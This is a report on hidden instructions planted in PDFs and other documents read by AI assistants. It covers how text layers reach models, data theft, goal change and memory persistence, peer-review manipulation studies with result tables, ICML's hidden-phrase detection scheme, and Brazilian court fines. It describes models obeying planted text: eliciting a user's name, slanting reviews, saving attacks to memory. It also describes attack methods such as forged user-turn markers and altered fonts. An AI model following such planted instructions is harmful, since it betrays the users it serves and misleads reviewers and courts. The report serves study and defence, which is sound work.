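# Hidden instructions in PDFs and other documents read by AI summarisers: data theft, changed goals and defences

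## How text in a PDF reaches a language model and can act as an instruction

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to summarise documents that strangers wrote, including job applications, supplier proposals, research papers, court filings and emails. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one small unit (a token) at a time. The document's author, or anyone who handles the file before it reaches the assistant, can add a planted instruction, which is text meant for the model and not for the human reader. If the model follows it, the assistant may write a slanted summary, do work the user never requested, save a false entry in its stored memory, or send private data to an outsider.

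In a prompt injection attack, a language model obeys text that it should treat as data. The injection is indirect when the text comes from a document, an email or a web page rather than from the user. The attack works because language models cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. It is hard to notice because a PDF can contain text that its pages do not show. Visible instructions can work too, and hiding them only keeps the human reader from seeing them and objecting.

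### The page and the text behind it

Adobe developed the Portable Document Format in the 1990s so that a document would look the same on any computer or printer, and the format still puts appearance first. *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022) examines a one-page file that reads "Hello World!". For the H, the file contains a position, a choice of font and a character code, which in this file is an exclamation mark. The font turns that code into the shape of an H, and a separate table records that the code stands for the letter H. A viewer can draw the page without the table, but a program that extracts text for a search engine or a language model needs it to identify the letter.

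A PDF with electronic text can therefore be read in two ways. A person sees the rendered page, which is an image, while software can extract the text layer, which is a set of characters. The format doesn't require the two to match, and extraction involves guesswork even with files no one has tampered with. Allison notes that the pieces of text may be stored in any order and that some programs leave out the spaces, so the extracting software has to work out both from coordinates. Sometimes the table of letters is missing. *Why PDF/A's conformance level "b" fails machine reading* (Hendall, 2026) describes archive files that look perfect but yield garbage or, worse, plausible text with some of the letters wrong and no error message.

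Sometimes a PDF's text layer differs from the visible page by accident. In 2005 the Multi-National Force in Iraq posted a PDF report on a shooting near Baghdad airport that had killed an Italian officer, with the classified passages obscured. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) recounts that copying and pasting those passages revealed the text. In other cases the difference is deliberate. Some scanners recognise the letters on a paper page and store them as invisible text over the picture, so that people can search and select them. This complicates any defence, because invisible text is a normal part of a scanned contract and its presence alone does not prove that someone has hidden an instruction.

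The text an AI summariser receives from a PDF can differ from what a person sees on the page in several ways. Text may be invisible or too small to read. It may lie off the page or beneath an image. It may be in metadata, comments or annotations, which a viewer may not display and an extraction program may or may not pass on. An altered font can also display different characters from the ones stored in the file.

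Altered fonts were a security problem before chat assistants existed. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) used them to attack three kinds of service that extracted text from PDFs without checking what the page displayed. They rebuilt the system that the networking conference INFOCOM used to match papers with reviewers and loaded it with 2,094 papers by 114 committee members of a security conference. They showed that an author could steer a submission to a chosen reviewer. They also got the plagiarism checker Turnitin to give copied text a low, natural-looking similarity score. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed their test documents under words that were not visible on the pages, but the attack failed on Google.

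None of those services took instructions, so a search engine that misread a file did no harm beyond misfiling it. Language models are exposed to the same trick, which Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied to them in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tried altered fonts on six AI platforms. Most of the systems that relied on the text layer extracted the wrong text, while those that recognised letters from the image of the page still extracted the correct text.

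### From file to answer

When a purchasing manager, for example, uploads a supplier's proposal as a PDF and asks an assistant for a summary, the file first goes through an ingestion pipeline, which converts it into text or images that a model can process.

The system first extracts a document's content, and vendors' documentation shows that the method varies. Anthropic's developer guide *PDF support* says that the system converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it, and OpenAI's *PDF files* describes the same combination. The model therefore receives everything in the text layer, including words that don't appear in the page image. Other routes supply only text. According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, the Claude app processes both images and text for a PDF of up to 100 pages, but only text for one of 101 to 1,000 pages. For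 ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists text and image processing for a PDF attached to a prompt, but text retrieval for a PDF stored as a project file. Office files can also lose visual content. Google's *Document understanding* says that Gemini receives documents other than PDFs as plain text, without charts or formatting, and OpenAI's *File inputs* describes a similar limit on embedded images and charts.

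If a supplier's proposal is 150 pages long, the Claude model that summarises it receives the text layer without images of the rendered pages, so it cannot check one against the other.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the application splits long files and whole folders of files into passages. For each passage it computes an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the manager asks about delivery terms, the software computes an embedding for the question too and fetches only the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. For text files, ChatGPT Enterprise places some of the text directly in the context window and stores some for search.

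Retrieval can hinder or help an attacker. A planted instruction never reaches the model if no question matches the passage containing it. But if a supplier's document stays in a company's shared store, an instruction in it can reach the model months later, when an employee who has never heard of the supplier asks a question that matches the passage.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), a benchmark for detecting hidden instructions, notes that converting a PDF to plain text can discard coordinates, font evidence and the settings that made text visible or invisible. A filter that inspects only the extracted words therefore lacks the best evidence against them, namely that a person reading the page could not see them.

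Next the application assembles the model's input by joining the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, earlier turns of the conversation and the retrieved passages. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

The model produces an answer from that sequence. If the assistant is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as search, file access or email, it may call a tool first. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, then the application runs the tool and adds the result to the sequence before the model continues. Each tool can therefore bring in more text written by strangers. It can also send data out, because a search query or web address that the model composes goes to somebody else's server.

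### Why the model has no firm boundary

SQL injection is a similar-looking problem in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so the database can never run the entry as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. The post gives the example of a recruiter whose system tells a model to score a CV against the job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The developer regards the scoring request as the instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as a single sequence of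 tokens and only predicts what comes next.

Developers try to restore the distinction between instructions and data by training models to rank the user's instructions above anything that looks like an instruction in a document, and by labelling outside content. These measures make an injection less likely to succeed, but they only shift a learned tendency, whereas a parameterised query prevents input from being run as a command. David C suggests that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manages to misuse.

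The tendency is also hard to train away because users usually want it. Willison observes that these models are useful because they follow instructions in content. Someone who uploads a form and asks for help filling it in wants the model to act on the directions printed on the form. A planted instruction may be worded identically to a legitimate one and differ only in whether the person who wrote it had the right to give it. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes the failure as data "promoted into authority".

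In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In an indirect attack, the attacker never uses the assistant and only leaves text where the assistant will read it. The researchers tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and on mock assistants they had built with search, email, an address book and a memory. Text on a web page could steer Bing Chat when it read the page, even if the text was invisible to the visitor. In one test, the text gave the model only the goal of getting the user's real name without raising suspicion. The model produced the small talk by itself and, in one session, got the name from a user posing as a journalist. In most cases, the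 planted text continued to influence the model for the rest of the conversation.

These demonstrations showed what could happen but did not measure how often. The mock assistants ran on prepared content, and the Copilot attack lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The models are also more than three years old, though the paper's description of the attack has lasted.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

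Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking and objects to the common use of "prompt injection" for any text that tricks a chatbot into misbehaving. The distinction matters for documents. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its training or rules forbid, such as giving instructions for a weapon, and the person who types it usually wants the result. Prompt injection is about whose instruction the model follows. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the issue because they think an embarrassing answer is the model vendor's problem, not theirs.

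Most planted instructions need no jailbreak because they call for ordinary actions that a user might request, such as praising a proposal, searching a mailbox or opening a web address. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still do any of these, and only the source of the request makes it an attack. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, similarly distinguish jailbreaking, which gets around the safety mechanisms inside the model, from prompt injection, which exploits the application around it.

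A planted instruction also needs a jailbreak when it calls for something the model would refuse to do even for its own user. Greshake and colleagues used one to make Bing Chat produce factually wrong summaries. They also found that jailbreaking was easier by the indirect route. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed jailbreak text, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page, apparently because Microsoft's filter checked only the chat box.

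### Three conditions for data theft

An assistant that can only write a summary for the person who asked has few ways to leak anything. Willison names three capabilities that together make theft possible:

- access to private data, such as a mailbox, a company's files or the conversation itself;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- an outward channel, any route by which the assistant can send data out.

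The purchasing manager's assistant meets the second condition as soon as it opens the supplier's PDF, and the first if it can also search the company's files. The third, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. The assistant could send an email, but it could also load an image from a web address or show a link for the user to click, since the address can carry the stolen data. One tool may also satisfy two conditions. In the scenario that Rall and colleagues studied, the agent's web search brought in the planted instruction and then carried the company's data out. In *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft*, Schneier found all three conditions in the agent that the workspace company Notion released in September 2025, with a PDF as the untrusted content.

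The three conditions make theft possible but not certain, because models do not behave the same way every time and often ignore planted text. Willison still advises users never to combine the three. He argues that an attacker can rephrase an instruction without limit, and that a filter that stops 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security. By mid-2025 he had listed more than a dozen products with this vulnerability, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He reported that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by removing the third condition, the channel through which data can leave. This stops the theft, but the model can still follow the planted text.

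### Goal change

A model that still follows some hidden instructions can do harm even if it has no way to send data out. Its goal can be changed, so that the assistant works towards something other than what the user requested. The model's trained weights stay the same, and the text that redirects it is in its input or in stored notes. There are three grades of goal change, which differ in how far the change reaches, depending on where that text ends up.

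At the lowest level, the planted text changes a single answer, so a user who asks for a summary gets one that is false, slanted or incomplete. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries, and also to slant its answers to suit a conservative or a liberal reader on political topics that the planted text had not mentioned. Users cannot easily catch this because they usually ask for summaries of documents they have not read.

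In the middle grade, the change affects a whole task. It may be mild, as when Howard gave two assistants an algebra quiz with one extra problem that existed only in the text layer, and both solved it along with the visible ones. It can also give an attacker control of the assistant. In the 2023 experiments, one of the mock assistants, once compromised, fetched new commands from a simulated attacker's server and followed them in its reply to the user.

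An injected instruction lasts longest when it is saved to memory that later sessions can read. Greshake and colleagues gave a mock assistant a simple notebook, and a planted instruction led it to save part of the attack in it. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, when the planted text took effect again. Deleting the original document would not have prevented this, because the assistant had already saved its own copy.

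## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers in research papers

Journals and conferences choose what to publish by peer review, in which other researchers read a manuscript, list its strengths and weaknesses and often score it. Most forbid reviewers to submit a report written by a language model, but the rule is hard to enforce. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey, reported in *Nature*, in which more than half of researchers used AI tools while reviewing, often against the rules. An author who expects a reviewer to use AI has a reason to write for the model as well as for the human reader.

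### The 2025 preprint affair

On 1 July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are manuscripts that authors post online before peer review. According to Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025), the lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, the National University of Singapore and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny type. They asked AI tools for a favourable review or told them to leave out the faults, and one gave reasons to recommend the paper. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* describes one preprint with the text directly below the abstract.

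Nature ran its own search and found 18 such preprints, with authors at 44 institutions in 11 countries, a count that Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* repeats. Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, which probably explains most of the gap between 14 and 44. Both totals are probably too low. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publish to Perish* that the psychologist Zhicheng Lin found the texts by searching for expected phrases, which an author can easily avoid. The idea probably spread from a November 2024 social media post in which the researcher Jonathan Lorraine suggested that authors getting harsh AI-written reviews hide guidance for the model.

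The authors disagreed about whether the practice was acceptable. An associate professor at KAIST, co-author of a paper due at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), called the hidden text inappropriate and said that the paper would be withdrawn. A Waseda professor defended the practice to Nikkei Asia as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences ban it. That defence fits the wording badly, because a request for praise benefits the paper without exposing the reviewer. A trap for lazy reviewers would leave a trace in the review that the author or editor could recognise.

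KAIST's press office said that the university had not known of the texts, did not tolerate them and would write guidelines on the use of AI. Gibney (2025) reported in *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* that authors or servers would withdraw some of the preprints. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct for its 2026 meeting. ICML's policy lets organisers reject a paper for them, according to the blog post *Prompt injection in peer review*. Publishers differed on the use of AI in reviewing, which Springer Nature allowed for parts of the process and Elsevier banned.

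### Which PDF readers pass on invisible text

A hidden instruction can only work if the reviewer's software passes it to the model. Keuper (2025) tested this step separately in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*. Keuper placed an instruction in ordinary black type, in white type and in tiny type above a paper's title, then checked what different tools extracted. For the two chat services, Keuper did this by asking the assistant a question about the file's content.

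| Tool | Black text | White text | Tiny text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (web) | passed on | passed on | passed on |
| Gemini (web) | passed on | missed | missed |
| PyMuPDF (software library) | passed on | passed on | passed on |
| Mistral OCR, given the PDF | passed on | passed on | passed on |
| Mistral OCR, given an image of the page | passed on | missed | missed |

Mistral OCR, a document-reading service, extracted the invisible text from the PDF but missed it in a picture of the same page. This is the cleanest comparison because only the input changed. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the same result from a side check. None of their models could see the white text in screenshots of two test files, though the models had read it in the PDFs.

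The result for Gemini is less certain. Keuper inferred that Google's service reads pages as images, but when Collu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a word from their hidden text appeared in a PDF, it answered yes. Google may have changed the service between the tests, or the service may handle files in more than one way. Either way, a reviewer cannot tell from an assistant's name how it reads a file.

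Reading the page as an image has drawbacks. Collu and colleagues note that character recognition makes mistakes and that a model given only the recognised text loses the figures, which matter in a scientific paper. Keuper expects more elaborate injections to get past this defence.

Sometimes an ingestion pipeline blocks the attack by accident. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of AI review systems, added hidden text after the conclusions of rejected papers. One system truncated long papers and would usually have dropped the hidden text, so the researchers had to insert it directly into the system's input.

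### Whether the instructions worked

Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that a Dutch news agency tried one of the real preprints on two chatbots. Perplexity recommended acceptance in the same words as the hidden text. ChatGPT at first identified the preprint as one of those in the news and called the hidden text an integrity violation, but its answer became much more enthusiastic after a slight rewording. The ChatGPT result is weak evidence of what a reviewer would have seen in early 2025, before the affair was public. An enthusiastic review also can't show that the hidden text had an effect unless someone also requests a review of the paper without that text.

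Collu and colleagues took two papers that ICLR had rejected, asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each, then added one of the real hidden instructions and asked again. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. GPT-4o already rated both papers highly, so the instruction had little room to raise the scores. But that doesn't explain why the model still listed weaknesses when the instruction told it not to. It had read the instruction, since it found it when the researchers asked whether the file contained one.

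They later tested all five instructions Lin had collected, with four different review requests, and again found no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings. A much longer text from an earlier study did raise the ratings. Collu and colleagues suggest that the five instructions failed because they conflicted with the reviewer's request and were not written in a form that made the model treat them as coming from the user.

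The researchers' own planted texts avoided both problems. They worded these as an extra preference of the user, compatible with asking for a review. They also put an imitation of the marker that an application uses to open the user's turn before the wording, which can make the document's text look like part of the request.

The main test used 26 rejected ICLR papers and GPT-4o. To get realistic requests, the researchers asked four academics what they would type to have a chatbot write their review. They ran every combination of paper, request and planted text ten times, uploading the PDFs by hand as a hurried reviewer would. Two of the five planted texts asked for a good review. A third asked the model to replace some letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, and a fourth asked it to mention an irrelevant mathematical theorem, so that the author could later prove that a model had read the file. The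 fifth imitated a user in a personal crisis, so that the assistant would offer help instead of reviewing.

| | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers tested | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Average rating, unaltered | 7.93 | 6.40 | 7.23 |
| Average rating, first request for praise | 9.79 | 9.39 | 7.78 |
| Average rating, second request for praise | 9.01 | 8.22 | 8.19 |
| Reviews with lookalike letters | 78% | 100% | 63% |
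| Reviews naming the theorem | 35% | 99% | 49% |
| No review produced | 100% | 100% | 35% |

The researchers could test only the imitated crisis on Claude Sonnet 4, because of limits on free use. After dozens of failures they wrote a version for Claude, and it prevented a review in all 40 attempts. Without the forged markers, the share of GPT-4o reviews with lookalike letters fell from 90% to zero for one paper and from 95% to 5% for another. The figures for GPT-4o are solid, but those for the other models rest on two papers, and all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

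Keuper used a larger sample and much simpler text, and got a more alarming result. The test used 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 and ten models. Each model filled in the conference's review form and was told that fewer than a quarter of papers are accepted. Keuper then added one of two short remarks to the papers, the first calling the paper very good and asking for high scores, the second calling it very bad and asking for low ones. The table shows how often each model's rating favoured acceptance. Human reviewers' ratings of the same papers favoured acceptance 43% of the time.

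| Model | Invalid ratings | No remark | Favourable remark | Unfavourable remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 7% | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
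| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 12% | 14% | 17% |

The unfavourable remark is the better test, because most of the five models that filled in the form correctly accepted nearly every paper even without a hidden remark. With the unfavourable remark, all five accepted none. The three models that hardly reacted to the remarks also gave scores that are not on the form in more than half of their reviews, and Keuper speculates that a model which follows instructions precisely is easier to manipulate for that reason. The remarks changed the models' verdicts far more than their descriptions of the papers. Their lists of strengths and weaknesses shifted measurably, but their summaries stayed about as close to the human reviewers' summaries as before, so a reader who checked only the summary would not have noticed the manipulation.

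These rates don't show how often an author would succeed, because Keuper put the remarks directly into the model's input, before the converted paper, rather than in the PDF. A user's own request would appear in a similar position, and text inside a document may have less influence.

In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) placed white text on the first page of the PDFs of 484 papers accepted by ICML. The text was an instruction to reject the paper with a low score, written in English or machine-translated into Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. No author would want this result, but accepted papers leave plenty of room for a score to fall. The English text lowered the score by an average of 6.2 points out of 10 and made the verdict harsher for 99% of the papers. The Japanese text lowered the score by an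 average of 5.2 points and the Chinese by 4.2, while the Arabic had almost no effect, lowering it by 0.05.

The study used only Llama 3, a small open model, and gave it the first 6,000 characters of each paper, so there was little other text to weaken the planted sentence's effect. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because its training was mostly in English. If so, a model with better Arabic would not have the same protection.

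### Results on newer models

By the end of 2025, researchers were repeating these tests on newer systems, some more carefully than others. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, planted text in ICLR papers and had GPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro review them. Most recommendations were weak acceptances. But the study reports scores only for the manipulated papers, and models had been generous with unaltered ones, so it is unclear how much the planted text affected the recommendations.

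Authors can also improve their hidden instructions by trial and error. *Give a Positive Review Only* compared a fixed instruction with one that the researchers revised repeatedly against a simulated reviewer. According to a summary by Gharami and colleagues, the fixed instruction raised scores significantly on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, and the revised one brought them near the maximum within a few rounds. A simple detector helped until the attacker adapted to it.

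Li and colleagues ran the largest of the later experiments, giving 12 models 898 papers from three conferences. They hid a blunt instruction, similar to the real ones of 2025, using the kind of altered font described in the previous section, so that a human reader saw something like a copyright notice. They then measured what share of the papers a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10 rose to 8 or more. Depending on the conference, the share was between 63% and 69% for Gemini 3 Flash, and between 63% and 71% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, despite its recent release in May 2026. It was below 5% for GPT-5.4, below 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero for GPT-5.4 mini.

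GPT-4o mini, an older model, raised its ratings of more than 90% of such papers from two of the conferences and 26% from the third. This limits Collu and colleagues' 2025 conclusion that the real instructions had not meaningfully affected peer review, because they tested those instructions only on GPT-4o. A reviewer using a different model might have got a different result.

The low rates for the GPT-5 family should also be treated with caution. GPT-5 mini raised only 7% to 8% of low-scoring papers to 8 or more in this experiment, but in Keuper's study the same model's acceptance rate went from 54% to either 100% or zero. The two studies measured success differently and used different text. Li and colleagues placed an order to disregard earlier instructions inside the paper, whereas Keuper's remark read like a user's opinion and came before the paper. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash,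 Li and colleagues found that wording mattered most and that repeating the instruction brought no consistent gain. A model that resists one crude, well-known phrase may therefore still follow a better-worded instruction. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested a wider range of approaches, with assumed roles, mixed languages and requests that looked like reviewing guidelines, and found AI reviewers built on state-of-the-art models broadly vulnerable.

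Models' leniency towards unaltered papers also has more than one explanation. In *Beyond Imitation*, rejected papers scored above the borderline for acceptance before they were altered. The researchers had downloaded them from a preprint server, and they point out that authors often revise a paper after a rejection and post only work they think is strong. That cannot explain Keuper's result, which came from comparing the models' ratings with first-round human reviews of the same version. Not all models are lenient, though. GPT-5.4 scored papers from both ICLR meetings about half a point lower than the human reviewers did.

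### Conference organisers who hide text themselves

For its 2026 meeting, ICML used the same weakness against reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' account, describes the conference's two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models at all, and Policy B allowed them to use the models to understand a paper and polish their reviews. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers did not assign Policy A to anyone who had strongly preferred Policy B.

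The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, asking a language model to include two particular phrases in the review. For each paper they drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. Because the draw was random, a reviewer who never saw the instruction would almost certainly not use both phrases by chance, however human reviewers tend to write. Ordinary detectors of AI text, by contrast, have to rely on style. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. People also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

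The search flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Library Learning Space explains that, with some exceptions, each paper must have an author who reviews other submissions. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were filling that role, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they were filling it for, about 2% of all submissions.

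The method came from *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, by Rao, Kumar and colleagues. Their tests, which included more than 38,000 human-written ICLR reviews, produced no false alarms. The method also worked against some attempts at evasion, such as having a second model paraphrase the review. But a reviewer can find the instruction and delete it, and the scheme was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may catch only the most careless cases, so 1% is a minimum.

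Shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models the organisers tried followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request for praise a few months later. The comparison is loose because the organisers do not name their models, but the difference in the requests probably explains the gap. Adding a harmless phrase doesn't conflict with writing an honest review, so a model has little reason to treat the instruction as an attack. Text planted by a thief would have the same advantage if it asked for something equally innocuous.

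### Arguments over the organisers' use

Organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS conference on machine learning also adopted the approach, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, calls it a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted-in AI reviews, but he helped invent the method and is giving his impression rather than survey results.

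Hidden text from conference organisers differs in important ways from hidden text by authors. A conference has the authority to check whether reviewers keep to its rules, and ICML's reviewers had agreed to a stated rule when they could have chosen the more permissive one. The phrases ICML planted did not favour any paper. An author who hides a request for praise has no such authority and gains from the deception. Collu and colleagues would also permit authors to hide text that only exposes or blocks the use of AI, which they regard as ethical. The conferences' bans make no such exception. One practical reason is that anyone who finds a hidden instruction must first work out who put it there.

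Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word files for reviewing, which made the hidden NeurIPS text visible. Auer took it for the authors' attempt at cheating and rejected the paper, and withdrew the complaint only after finding a second paper with hidden text and a discussion of it online. NeurIPS tells reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer may mark a paper down without asking. A blind reviewer whose screen reader speaks the text layer aloud could make the same mistake.

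ICML's low error rate may not apply to NeurIPS either. The phrases The Transmitter quotes from the NeurIPS text are ordinary openings that a human reviewer might well write, and Atito found the same instruction in all four papers under review. If every paper carried the same phrases, the calculation based on random pairs would not hold. Outsiders cannot check this because the NeurIPS committee declines to give details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

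When ICML rejected a paper because of its designated reviewer's conduct, the rejection also penalised the co-authors, whether or not they knew about that conduct. This gives research groups a strong incentive to police each other, but it also punishes some people who broke no rule.

Hidden checks will also stop working if vendors succeed in making models ignore instructions in documents, and software that screens files for hidden text will flag the organisers' checks along with any other hidden text. ICLR's rule for 2026 lets authors and reviewers use language models if they disclose it, and holds them responsible for whatever the model writes. The rule does not depend on models obeying hidden instructions, but the organisers still have to find people who don't disclose their use.

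## Hidden instructions found in court filings, company reports and invoices

Planted instructions have also turned up in documents unrelated to research. In 2026, judges found them in court filings, a finance researcher found some in a company's report, and email security firms found them in fraudulent invoices. Anyone who opens the file can usually prove that the text is there, but finding out whether an AI system ever followed it is much harder.

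### The labour court in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers about 84,250 reais over white text on the white background of a petition. Sagin calls the ruling Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an explanation written for the Mato Grosso bar association. The case was a routine employment claim worth 842,500 reais, in which a worker sought recognition as an employee, severance, overtime and hazard pay.

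The hidden text instructed any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received. In a Brazilian lawsuit the defendant contests the claim, so the wording best fits a chatbot that the employer's lawyer might use to draft a defence. Sagin adds that the text could also have affected a draft decision if the judge had relied on AI.

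Accounts differ on who found the hidden text. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed irregularities in the document and changed the font colour. JetStream Security, a vendor that published an English translation of the ruling, reports that the judge was reviewing the petition with Galileu, a generative AI tool for the courts, which identified the text. The Tom's Hardware article *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* also credits the court's AI, and puts the fine at $16,000. Both versions can be true if Galileu flagged the passage and the judge then changed its colour to check.

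No AI system is known to have obeyed the instruction. The employer never responded to the claim, so there was no defence that a chatbot could have weakened. Galileu, the only AI system known to have read the petition, may have flagged the text.

Brazil's code of civil procedure allows a fine of up to 20% of a claim's value for an offence against the dignity of justice. The judge chose 10%, weighing the seriousness of the conduct and the need to deter others against the lack of concrete harm. The judge held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the petition, so the lack of harm did not excuse them. By that reasoning, it doesn't matter whether anyone used AI to read the document or whether the text fooled it.

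The harder legal question was whether the lawyers should pay the fine, because the code generally exempts them and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge ruled that the exemption protects lawyers' independence in representing clients and does not cover sabotage of the court system. Sagin finds this sound, but the ruling departs from the code's general rule, so an appeal would probably focus on it. It is unclear whether the lawyers appealed. The judge did not blame their client, who lacked the technical knowledge and had no part in the drafting, and the client still won part of the claim. The court also reported the lawyers to the Pará bar and to the regional labour court's inspectorate.

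### More cases in Brazil

Other Brazilian courts have punished similar conduct. The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, a labour appeal court, found an instruction to grant every request in a worker's appeal, written in white text at the end of the document. This time the instruction was plainly aimed at the court, which imposed a fine and ordered disciplinary and criminal inquiries.

In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer 32,800 reais for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). An appeal judge refused the lawyer's request to suspend the decision, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). At the end of July, the state's bar council upheld the provisional suspension of two lawyers under investigation for hidden prompts, according to PB Agora's *Mantida suspensão de advogados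 que usaram prompt oculto de IA na PB* (2026). By October, a case had reached the Supreme Court, where Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer 5,000 reais, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026). The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on government buildings in Brasília. No AI system is known to have followed the hidden instructions in any of these cases.

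Brazilian courts are an obvious target because they use AI so widely. Sagin cites official figures from 2023 showing that a national store of court records held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents, all converted to plain text for use by AI models. After conversion, a hidden instruction appears as ordinary text alongside the visible argument, but anyone who searches the store can also find it years later. Sagin believes that the courts' main protection is compulsory human review of AI output, and warns lawyers not to assume that the systems filter out hidden text.

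Brazilian courts have started to treat hiding instructions in filings as a separate offence. The state court of Rondônia issued a technical note on it in 2025, before the Parauapebas ruling. A note by CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, distinguishes it from the better-known problem of lawyers citing cases that a chatbot invented. Those lawyers are negligent because they failed to check, but hiding a command is deliberate and counts as procedural fraud. Brazilian cases may have risen partly because judges now know what to look for.

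### A filing in Connecticut

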